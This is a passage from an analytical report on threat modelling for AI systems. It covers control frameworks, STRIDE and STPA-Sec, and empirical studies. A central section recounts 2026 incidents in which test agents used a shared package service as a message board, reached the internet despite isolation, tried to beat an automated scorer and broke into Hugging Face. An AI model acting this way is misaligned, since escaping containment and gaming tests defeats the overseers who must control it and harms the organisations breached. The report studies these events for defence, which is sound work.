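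Copying a list of controls can also leave out the best match. AC-24 covers applying access decisions to each request, which is close to what the central program does. DoD lists it for the development of AI systems but not for systems in use, where the purchasing agent would need it. DoD also has one column of controls for the model and another for the infrastructure that hosts it. The software that connects an agent to its tools doesn't clearly belong in either, so a team has to assign responsibility for it explicitly.

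The Defense Department's tables give little help in matching a particular threat to a particular control. For systems in use, the department lists 23 threats, including model extraction, injection attacks and denial of service. It gives one general mitigation for all 23, covering configuration, identification, encryption, scanning and monitoring. None of the threats is specific to agents. Compromised components appear in the table for design and purchasing, although an attacker may compromise the tracker years after the manufacturer bought it. NIST's outline is more helpful because each control refers to numbered attacks in the agency's 2025 classification, so the manufacturer can start with an attack and find the controls that address it.

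Both documents also assign threat modelling differently from the six agencies. DoD lists it only for model development, although it includes a general risk assessment for systems in use. NIST also covers deployment, but describes threat modelling as the developers' job. An integrator that followed either document closely might leave threat modelling to a developer that has never seen the integrator's finance system.

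The manufacturer could borrow two procedures from the Defense Department. The department's teams may choose which controls are appropriate and feasible, but they must document deviations and track unresolved risks until they close them, and a named official decides whether the system may operate. At the manufacturer, the finance director could take that role. The department also requires a written agreement before an AI system interacts with systems outside its boundary, partly so that defenders do not mistake the AI's activity for an attack. In the purchasing scenario, defenders mistake an attack for the agent's normal activity. An agreement that states the agent's normal hours, suppliers and amounts would help prevent both mistakes, because the monitoring software could then flag anything unusual.

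### Finding threats that STRIDE misses

Analysts using STRIDE should find several of the threats to the purchasing agent. Using a stolen login is spoofing, changing a contract is tampering, and exploiting a confused deputy is elevation of privilege. STRIDE is less suited to failures in which every component works as intended.

Suppose the manufacturer also has a warehouse agent. The purchasing agent approves a payment once the warehouse agent has marked the goods as received, and the warehouse agent accepts an approved payment as evidence of delivery. If the tracker wrongly reports a delivery to either agent, each can cite the other's record, and the records agree even though nobody has seen the goods. A team that examined each agent separately could easily conclude that both were working properly.

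Several methods are meant to catch such problems. OWASP's list for agentic applications is the quickest to use. Besides goal hijacking, it includes tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, failures that cascade between agents, and people's excessive trust in what an agent tells them. The entry on cascading failures might prompt the manufacturer to look at how its two agents depend on each other, but the list can't show where the dependency is.

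MAESTRO, which the security researcher Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model, through data and the agent's software framework, to the other agents around it. Analysts look for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. This would help the manufacturer trace a false date from the tracker through the purchasing agent to the warehouse. The method is harder to apply to layers that a supplier runs and doesn't describe.

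The six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its security version, STPA-Sec. The analysis works backwards from the losses an organisation wants to avoid. For the manufacturer, it would go roughly like this.

1. The team names the losses, such as paying for goods that never arrived or running out of a critical part.
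2. It draws who controls what. The finance director sets rules for the purchasing agent, the agent instructs the payment system, and the warehouse and the bank report back.
3. For each instruction, it asks what happens if the instruction is missing, wrong for the circumstances, badly timed, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Approving a payment before the goods arrive is badly timed.
4. It looks for the causes. An attacker might have altered the tracker, or the agent might be relying on a report that merely repeats its own decision.
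5. It changes the design. The warehouse agent may now record a delivery only after an employee scans the goods.

The fourth step exposes the circular approval whether or not there is an attacker. STPA-Sec also covers harm from inaction, such as when the agent fails to pay a critical supplier and production stops. The drawback is effort, because the team needs people who understand the business as well as people who understand the software.

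The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that analysing individual components isn't enough for agents because many risks come from interactions. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment in which teams analysed the same agent with STRIDE and with STPA-Sec. They recommend OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS for modelling threats to agents, but acknowledge that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models focus on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks unique to agents. They include OWASP's agentic list only among the further resources and don't mention MAESTRO.

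Without tests comparing the methods, it makes sense to put more effort into the parts of the system where an attack could do more harm. The manufacturer could use STRIDE and OWASP's list for the whole system and reserve STPA-Sec for payments. To gather its own evidence, it could give two small teams the same diagram and have each use a different method, then count the threats that only one team found and the design changes that resulted from those threats. Differences in skill would affect the result, so one trial would provide weak evidence at best.

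### Should an agent do this job?

The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent with access to bank accounts and contracts falls outside that limit. Yet the agencies begin their guidance by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work. They give no figures, but if they are right, many organisations have already gone beyond this advice.

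The guidance is hard to apply as a strict ban because it includes detailed controls for high-impact actions, which an organisation that kept to harmless tasks would rarely need. These controls include fresh proof of identity before each privileged call and human approval for high-stakes decisions. The agencies also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, with the option of reducing them after a failure. This staged approach is more practical for an organisation that already has agents in sensitive roles, although the agencies do not say what evidence would justify moving to the next stage.

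The US Defense Department sets no comparable limit, even though one of the six agencies, the National Security Agency, belongs to it. DoD's guide, ten months older than the agencies' advice, lets each part of the department set its own risk tolerance. It also explains how to authorise weapon systems that use AI, which are subject to a separate directive on autonomy.

Rough figures show why the manufacturer might want the agent anyway, and why it should still restrict it. If the agent saves five minutes on each of the 400 invoices, it saves about 33 hours a month, or €16,000 a year at €40 an hour. A single fraudulent payment of €60,000 would wipe out almost four years of savings. Having an employee spend five minutes on each of the 40 riskiest payments would use up only a tenth of the savings. Letting the agent make those payments alone would make financial sense only if fraud were extremely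 rare, and the manufacturer has no record from which to estimate how often it occurs.

The manufacturer can also split the job. An agent that reads incoming invoices and flags discrepancies can do only limited harm if it has no access to the payment system. Comparing an invoice with an order and a delivery record doesn't require an agent, because ordinary software can do it with fixed rules that an attacker can't override with written instructions. The agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions first, including dropping tasks of little value. For example, if the manufacturer requires three approvals for a box of screws, it could drop two of them before automating any.

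## The 2026 test-environment breaches: when the model is the threat

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker had hijacked the agents, and the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. The six agencies concentrate threat modelling on deployment, but in this case threat modelling at that stage would have come too late.

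### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

The first signs came two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the service as a message board.

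| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during a test | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service, on which they had gained administrator rights | Rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests |
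| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the activity until 19 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained extensive access to OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped the test, made the connection to Hugging Face and published a first account |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on production systems, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a company OpenAI does not name and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud firm Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible.

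OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour over six days on its premises. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

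### What the agents were after

OpenAI concluded that the agents were cheating by looking for the test's solutions online. Hugging Face reached a similar view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

METR found a different motive for the attack, which grew out of the agents' attempts to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to reject it if they had cheated. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without the attack.

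METR's account of the motive is more convincing, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. The motive affects which controls a team should choose. A team that thought the agents wanted the answers might lock the answers away, which would not have removed the reason for the attack.

Both reports connect the behaviour to impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they were allowed to work longer. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing became more common during one of the prototype's training runs. The findings on training come only from OpenAI, as they were outside METR's remit.

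### Breaches at other companies

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches, and several of the three companies' breaches involved misconfigured tests run with an outside contractor. OpenAI described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the contractor Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face case, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

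A misconfigured test can cause a break-in even if the model behaves as its developer intended. Suppose a laboratory tells a model to attack a practice network, but a contractor has accidentally connected the model to a real one. The model then follows its instructions but attacks the wrong target. Training it to stay within its task may not help, because it may be unable to tell that the target is real.

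### Four assumptions that failed

An ordinary threat analysis of a test environment would probably have assumed the following.

| Assumption | Where it failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are outside | OpenAI | About 700 agents under test attacked another company, and METR found reasoning that recognised the attack as outside their task |
| The test environment is isolated | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but could reach a shared service that had one; Anthropic's models reached real organisations |
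| The contractor has configured the test correctly | Several of the breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google | The tests were misconfigured |
| The model is an asset to protect | OpenAI | OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July but kept testing the model that had helped to compromise it |

The second assumption is the easiest to check on a data-flow diagram. A diagram of only the test machines would have made them look isolated, but including the package service would have shown two routes out of the test, one to the internet and one to the other agents. A requirement should therefore count training and test environments, and every service they share with anything else, as part of the system.

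The fourth assumption explains why the July repairs were not enough. Responders had found a damaged service and fixed its flaws, but about a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet through a different flaw. If the threat register had listed the model as a threat actor, responders would also have had to consider what it would do next.

### Describing a model as a threat actor

A register describes a threat actor by its access, capabilities and aims. For a model under test, access means everything it can reach from its machine, including other agents. Its capabilities are harder to describe, because the laboratory is running the test to find out what they are. The environment therefore has to withstand a stronger model than the laboratory expects. OpenAI's new design puts separate controls on the network around each machine or service, in case any one of them is compromised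 through an unknown flaw.

A model's aims come from its training and its task, so the laboratory can change them, unlike a criminal's. It could remove tasks that cannot be solved, or reward an agent for reporting that it is stuck. Removing unsolvable tasks is difficult because, as METR points out, it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable. A task that no model solves today may also be useful for measuring the next model.

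Running more agents also raises the risk. If an agent looks for a way out in one run in 10,000, a batch of 30,000 runs has about a 95% chance of including at least one such attempt, by the formula used earlier for repeated attacks. The attempts at OpenAI were not independent, because the agents shared what they found and one agent's success helped hundreds of others.

For the same reason, a large reduction in bad behaviour may not be enough. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. A hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven, and a single agent set up the main message board.

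### Dividing the work between laboratory and contractor

If a contractor runs the test, each side may assume that the other has checked the boundary. The contract should settle at least these points:

- The laboratory lists the systems the model may touch, and the contractor demonstrates that the model cannot reach any others.
- Someone who did not configure the network checks it from inside the test machine before the model starts, and again after every change.
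- Both sides monitor the test, and either can stop it without the other's consent.
- A named person informs any outside organisation the model has reached, within a fixed time.

ETSI's two main roles, developer and system operator, do not clearly cover a testing contractor. The contractor does not create the model, so it is not a developer. If it runs the model on its own infrastructure, it arguably "deploys" the model and becomes a system operator, with its own duty to analyse threats. If it only designs the tasks, it has neither role. Threat analysis requirements should therefore name testing contractors.

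### When to stop and when to restart

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff missed their best chance to prevent it. They had connected an alert to agents using a message board during a test, but still advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this as one of several missed warnings. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not recognise the message board's significance at the time.

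A stopping condition written in advance makes such a decision depend less on whoever is on call. For example, a laboratory could stop any test in which a model contacts a system that is not on the approved list. In August, OpenAI adopted a rule for alerts that suggest a breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule covers tests and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

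OpenAI estimates that the monitoring this rule requires adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of runs would also produce 20 false alarms in a batch of 20,000 agents. A laboratory that had to pause everything 20 times would soon be tempted to loosen the rule, so it needs a way to stop one run or one type of test at a time.

In response, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room on 9 November. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds and does not rely on each research team to build its own off switch. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that calculation after it knew what to look for, so the next unfamiliar behaviour may take longer to detect.

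Tests also need a condition for restarting. In July, OpenAI resumed testing once it had repaired the flaws it knew about, although it had not explained why agents had been looking for them. A stricter condition would require the developer to explain the behaviour and show, with a test, that its changes have affected that behaviour.

The new arrangements soon faced a real case on 20 September, when another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with no internet access for frontier training, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Singh dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits the 11-day halt. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

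### Safety cases for training runs

During the September halt, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to document the safety of a frontier model before they continue any reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says this documentation should ideally be a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had extended the use of safety cases to decisions about whether to develop a model.

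Unlike a threat register, a safety case has to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a training run, part of it might look like this:

1. The laboratory claims that agents in this run cannot reach the public internet.
2. It lists every service the agents can reach and explains why none of them leads outside.
3. It supplies the results of a recent exercise in which people and capable models tried to get out.
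4. It assumes that one control has failed, and shows that another would contain the agents or that staff could stop them in time.
5. A reviewer who did not design the environment accepts the argument or refuses permission to continue.

An honest attempt at the second step in June would have identified the package service. But a team that believed the environment was isolated could have written a confident safety case based on that mistaken belief. The exercise in the third step is the best protection against this, especially if outsiders take part. In October, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, months after the company began tightening them.

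OpenAI calls safety cases a goal to work towards and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new abilities bring new complexity. But it has begun to use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.

These reviews are internal. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is supposed to complement the safety cases. Apollo may publish its findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than employees, despite the promise of equal access that OpenAI's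 chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. An assessor that can publish criticism but cannot stop a training run has less power than an FDA reviewer, who can keep a medical device off the market.

### Security or alignment?

People disagree about whether this behaviour belongs in a security analysis or in alignment work, which tries to make models act as their developers intend.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes the security view and points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Shared logins, a poorly isolated service and an alert that nobody acted on would have helped a human intruder too. Security teams know how to fix these problems, but nobody can yet train a model that reliably stays within its task. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment and so relies heavily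 on containment.

The first argument for alignment is that a firewall cannot correct the cause of the incident. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and had sometimes rewarded it for going outside its task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. Containment also becomes less useful as a model leaves the laboratory, because employees and customers want it to use the internet and change their files. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" and feared it might be the last such warning.

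A threat analysis can include the model as a threat without settling why it misbehaved. It has to establish what the model could reach and how much harm it could do. Better alignment counts as a control, like training a model to resist prompt injection. It lowers the likelihood of misbehavior but leaves the impact score unchanged. Alignment researchers still have to find the cause, because a security team that only closes the routes a model has used may face a new one after every repair.

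Assigning the problem to only one team is also risky. OpenAI found that such behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents. It now plans to specify which safety and security staff must respond and who has the authority to stop the activity.

### Which requirements apply

The texts discussed so far differ in how far they cover a model that attacks during a test.

| Text | What it covers | What it leaves out |
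|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | AI models count as insiders against whom the developer must protect itself | Its security commitment concerns the developer's model, not a victim such as Hugging Face |
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI's compliance framework includes some internal use | It lets developers choose the strength of their security |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | The whole life cycle, and the permissions an AI system holds on other systems | It does not tell developers to list the model as a threat actor |
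| The six agencies' guidance | Agents that exceed their task without an attacker | It is only advice |
| Article 15(5) of the AI Act | High-risk systems | Attackers who are not "unauthorised third parties", such as the developer's own model |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Californian and the EU rules, applies to internally used models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The Hugging Face incident seems to involve such a risk. A developer that interpreted the rules more narrowly, or relied on the AI Act's disputed research exemptions, might still leave out a research prototype.

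A court may have to decide some of these questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and counts the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The company wants common standards so that careful developers do not lose out to careless ones. Its first threshold would prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

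## Studies of how well threat analysis works

Requirements for threat analysis rest on the assumptions that people who search systematically will find most of the important threats, and that their findings will make systems safer. There is little evidence for either. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) note in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies have examined how organisations apply threat modelling, even though it is considered best practice.

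### Precision and recall

Researchers often judge a threat analysis by its precision, the share of listed threats that are correct, and its recall, the share of true threats that were found. If a system faces 20 true threats and a team lists 15 threats, of which 12 are correct, the team's precision is 12 ÷ 15, or 80%, and its recall is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%.

The three incorrect entries waste some time, but an engineer will probably notice the errors when trying to fix them. The eight missing threats are more dangerous because nothing in the register shows that they are missing. A reviewer can judge the register's precision by reading it, but learns very little about its recall. Researchers can measure recall only because they prepare their own list of true threats. Both measures also count every threat equally, so a team could find 19 of the 20 threats and still miss the most serious one.

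### Students using STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) tested the effectiveness of STRIDE, on which Microsoft had never published figures. Over three years, the researchers observed 57 computer science students in the last year of a master's degree. Working in small teams, the students analysed a system for producing digital newspapers and selling them to subscribers. Each team drew a data-flow diagram and looked for threats in it using a published catalogue. The researchers then checked each team's list against the threats in the catalogue that applied to the system.

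| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 students in 10 teams | 16 students in 4 teams |
| System | No security controls yet | Login checks and permissions in place |
| Correct threats per hour of searching | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | 81% | 76% |
| Average recall | 36% | 31% |

On average, the teams were right about most of the threats they listed but missed about two-thirds of those that applied. Results varied widely between teams. In the first two years, the best found 53 of 55 threats and the weakest found 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time did not find more correct threats. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a team's confidence is a poor guide to how good its analysis is.

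Students may perform differently from professionals, although these students had more training in the method than most practitioners at Microsoft. A threat also counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a student who thought of a real attack that the catalogue lacked could have lost marks. This probably mattered little for a newspaper system, but it would matter a lot for an AI system, because researchers keep discovering new attacks.

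Most of the missed threats were in two of STRIDE's categories, denial of service and information disclosure. Scandariato and colleagues looked in these categories for threats that teams regularly missed and found none. Different teams therefore seem to miss different threats, so an organisation could improve its recall by having two teams work separately and merging their lists. If their omissions were independent, two teams, each with a recall of 36%, would together find 1 − 0.64², or 59%, of the threats. The real gain would be smaller because some threats are hard for everyone to spot. The organisation would also have to pay for two analyses.

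The study also gives weak evidence that threat analysis can improve a design. In the third year, the four teams wrote security requirements for logins and permissions both before and after using STRIDE. At first, they assumed that the system would somehow check who its users were. After using STRIDE, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. STRIDE may have caused the improvement, but the students were also working on the same problem for the second time, and no comparison group did so without STRIDE.

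*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined each element of a diagram separately with teams that examined each interaction between elements. The teams that examined interactions did slightly better, but the two groups did not differ significantly in precision or in correct threats per hour. The experiment also did not show that the variants were equally good. An earlier experiment had suggested that examining interactions suited experts better.

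Evidence on other methods is no more decisive. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which 63 students used attack trees and misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse each function of a system. Attack trees may have helped the students find more threats, but the experimenters did not check whether the threats were correct. These results give a regulator little reason to prescribe one method, so ETSI's decision to leave the choice open looks sensible. They better support asking for a second, independent analysis of important systems.

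### New York City Cyber Command

The students' analyses did not lead to changes in a working system. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied 25 people who could make such changes, all employees of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks. None had applied a threat modelling method before.

The researchers taught employees a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military strategy. An employee identifies the asset that everything else depends on, works out what could stop it from functioning and who could cause that, and writes a plan to prevent it. Each employee took a one-hour class and then applied the method to their own job in an individual session. On average, they needed 37 minutes to produce a plan.

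The 25 plans contained 147 security measures. The employees considered 33% of them new, 31% improvements to existing measures, and 36% already implemented well enough by the agency. Two of the agency's leaders judged that 24 of the plans would probably address the threats, but that only 16 had enough detail for immediate use. After 30 days, 21 employees said they had implemented at least one of their measures, and 20 said they were using the method's ideas in their daily work.

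The researchers returned to the agency's records after 120 days and found several concrete results:

- The agency had introduced multi-factor authentication for 80 accounts. It stopped attempts to take over five privileged accounts.
- It had installed 1,331 sensors on machines that it had not monitored before. They revealed 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- It had invited outside researchers to look for flaws for 24 hours. They found three in a public web server, and the agency fixed them.

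The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. The agency might have introduced multi-factor authentication anyway, or a different two-hour course might have prompted the same changes. New sensors were also bound to reveal previously unseen attempts, so the 541 detections do not show that fewer attacks succeeded. The employees had volunteered, and the leaders who judged the plans worked at the same agency. Still, the study shows that employees with little training will act on the threats they find, which the student experiments could not show.

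Neither Scandariato's nor Stevens's study concerned an AI system. Their results probably apply to the conventional parts of an AI system, such as its servers and logins, but they give little indication of whether a team would notice a poisoned dataset or an instruction hidden in an email.

### What AI practitioners do

Researchers studying AI practitioners have mainly asked them about their worries and habits, which gives weaker evidence than checking their work. In an early example, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems.

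Asked which attack would harm them most, ten of the 28 organisations chose poisoning. None chose a supply-chain attack, although 26 built their systems with other organisations' software tools or services. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already secure against such attacks, and some organisations left security to the companies whose models they rented. Most of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, and none were start-ups, so organisations in general may have been even less prepared.

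*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17% had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five people described attacks on machine learning itself, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A threat analysis that considered only outside hackers would have missed one of the poisoning cases, in which a partner company's workers felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

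The survey relied on personal contacts and online communities, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. It also appeared before ChatGPT, when few companies had a language model that read text from strangers. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggested that practitioners' low concern might be justified, because companies gave outsiders little access to their models. That explanation does not apply to an assistant like the law firm's, which anyone can reach by email.

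The UK government has published two more recent surveys. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) covered businesses in sectors where the use of AI or the potential harm from an attack was high. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered businesses and charities generally.

| | DSIT | DSIT and the Home Office |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | January and February 2024 | August to December 2025 |
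| Who answered the question about AI | 239 businesses that used AI | The 31% of businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it |
| Had security practices for AI | 40% | 24% |
| Main weakness | Too many medium and large businesses to represent the whole economy | Some of these businesses had not started using AI |

The two surveys covered different groups, so the lower figure in the second does not show that practices got worse. Neither survey included a question specifically about whether organisations had analysed the threats to their AI systems. The share that had done so is probably below 24%, since a business could answer yes if its only measure was a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot.

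Answers to another question in the 2024 survey support this suspicion. DSIT's interviewers asked the 150 businesses that had or planned security practices for AI what those practices were. The most common answer was firewalls, at 27%, while 29% could not say. Some interviewees did not work in IT, which may explain part of the 29%.

The results for integrators and other buyers of AI are especially discouraging. In the 2024 survey of 350 businesses, only 31% of those that had bought ready-made AI products had security practices for them. Of all 350, including those that only planned to use AI, 39% expected no particular security features from AI suppliers and another 33% were unsure. ETSI requires developers to warn about unresolved threats, but a buyer with no expectations is unlikely to notice if that warning is missing or useless.

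### Language models as analysts

A language model can turn a description of a system into a list of threats within minutes. This is attractive because finding one correct threat took an average of 33 minutes in the first two years of the STRIDE study. Earlier software also generated lists of threats. When the study began, Microsoft had a prototype that turned a data-flow diagram into a very long list that the user had to prune. Microsoft later replaced it with a tool that showed only which STRIDE categories applied to each element. Lists can be unmanageable even for small systems. The students' diagrams in the first two years had an average of only 14 elements, but applying every relevant catalogue entry to every element gave an average of 214 threats.

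An organisation can test a language model much as Scandariato and colleagues tested their students. It gives the model a system that experts have already analysed, then counts the correct, invented and missing threats. Suppose the model analyses the system from the earlier example, which has 20 true threats. It lists 40 threats, and 14 of them are correct. The team had already found 10 of those 14. None of the team's errors match the model's.

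| | Team | Language model | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Precision | 80% | 35% | 36% |
| Recall | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The model raises the team's recall from 60% to 80%, but the team has to check 30 new entries to find four more true threats. At five minutes per entry, this takes two and a half hours, or about 38 minutes for each new threat, which is no faster than the students' average. The checking may still be worthwhile, because the last few threats are usually harder to find than the first. The organisation should measure the checking time as well as the model's speed, since checking 200 suggestions could take more time than the model saved.

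Scoring a model by its agreement with experts can be misleading, because a model that omits a threat the experts also missed, such as indirect prompt injection, can still get a perfect score. The reference list should therefore include threats that testers or real incidents have confirmed. The organisation should also test the model on a system whose threat analysis has never been published, because the model may have learned the answers to a public example during training.

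An attacker could target a model used to draft a threat analysis. If the model reads a supplier's documents, one of them could contain a hidden instruction to leave out a threat. A cautious team would write its own list of threats before looking at the model's, so that the model's omissions do not carry over into the team's list.

### The paperwork objection

Some evidence supports the objection that, if threat analysis becomes compulsory, organisations may produce the documents and change nothing. New York City Cyber Command followed city policies and industry standards before its staff learned threat modelling, yet some privileged accounts lacked multi-factor authentication. Of the 25 employees, 13 were unsure which policies or programmes applied. One who did know told Stevens and colleagues that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment".

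Documentation also takes time. In the first two years of the STRIDE study, the students spent as long writing up threats as finding them. When the researchers included the writing time, the students' rate fell from 1.8 correct threats an hour to 0.9.

The New York study is also evidence against the objection. Employees found gaps that the standards had left after about two hours of training and analysis, which suggests that threat analysis can catch problems that a fixed list of controls misses. But these employees had volunteered, and their leaders supported the changes. A company that analyses threats only because a customer insists may benefit much less.

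Requiring a minimum number of hours or pages would be a poor choice, because the students who spent more time did not find more correct threats. An assessor learns more by picking a threat from the register and asking what changed because of it. An FDA reviewer can do this by following a threat to its control and test. Developers still need some documentation so that they can warn integrators about the threats they found.

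Assessors could also include false items as a check, as researchers have done. Stevens and colleagues mixed an invented participant's results with the real ones, and both leaders spotted and rejected them. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in their questionnaire, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. An assessor could give a team a copy of its own register with one false threat added and one real threat removed, then ask the team to find the changes, which would be hard for a team that had only filled in a template.

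### Fewer incidents?

None of these studies shows that requiring threat analysis leads to fewer incidents. Kumar and colleagues cite the closest evidence, which comes from Microsoft. After the company introduced its Security Development Lifecycle, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database software. However, these figures measure weaknesses that someone might exploit, not incidents. Threat modelling was also only one part of the programme, so the whole reduction cannot be attributed to it.

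Comparing organisations that analyse threats with those that do not would be misleading, and could make threat analysis look harmful. In the 2025/2026 UK survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. Large businesses were also far more likely to have a formal plan for responding to incidents. These plans are unlikely to have caused the breaches, since large businesses are bigger targets and may be better at noticing attacks. Grosse and colleagues similarly found that organisations that had already experienced attacks on their AI systems tended to have more security measures.

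A fairer test would choose at random who has to meet a requirement first. For example, a government department could require a randomly chosen half of its suppliers to analyse threats this year and the other half next year, then compare the two groups' incidents during the first year. The test would have to be large. If 10% of suppliers normally have a serious incident each year and threat analysis reduces this to 7.5%, the department would need about 2,000 suppliers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

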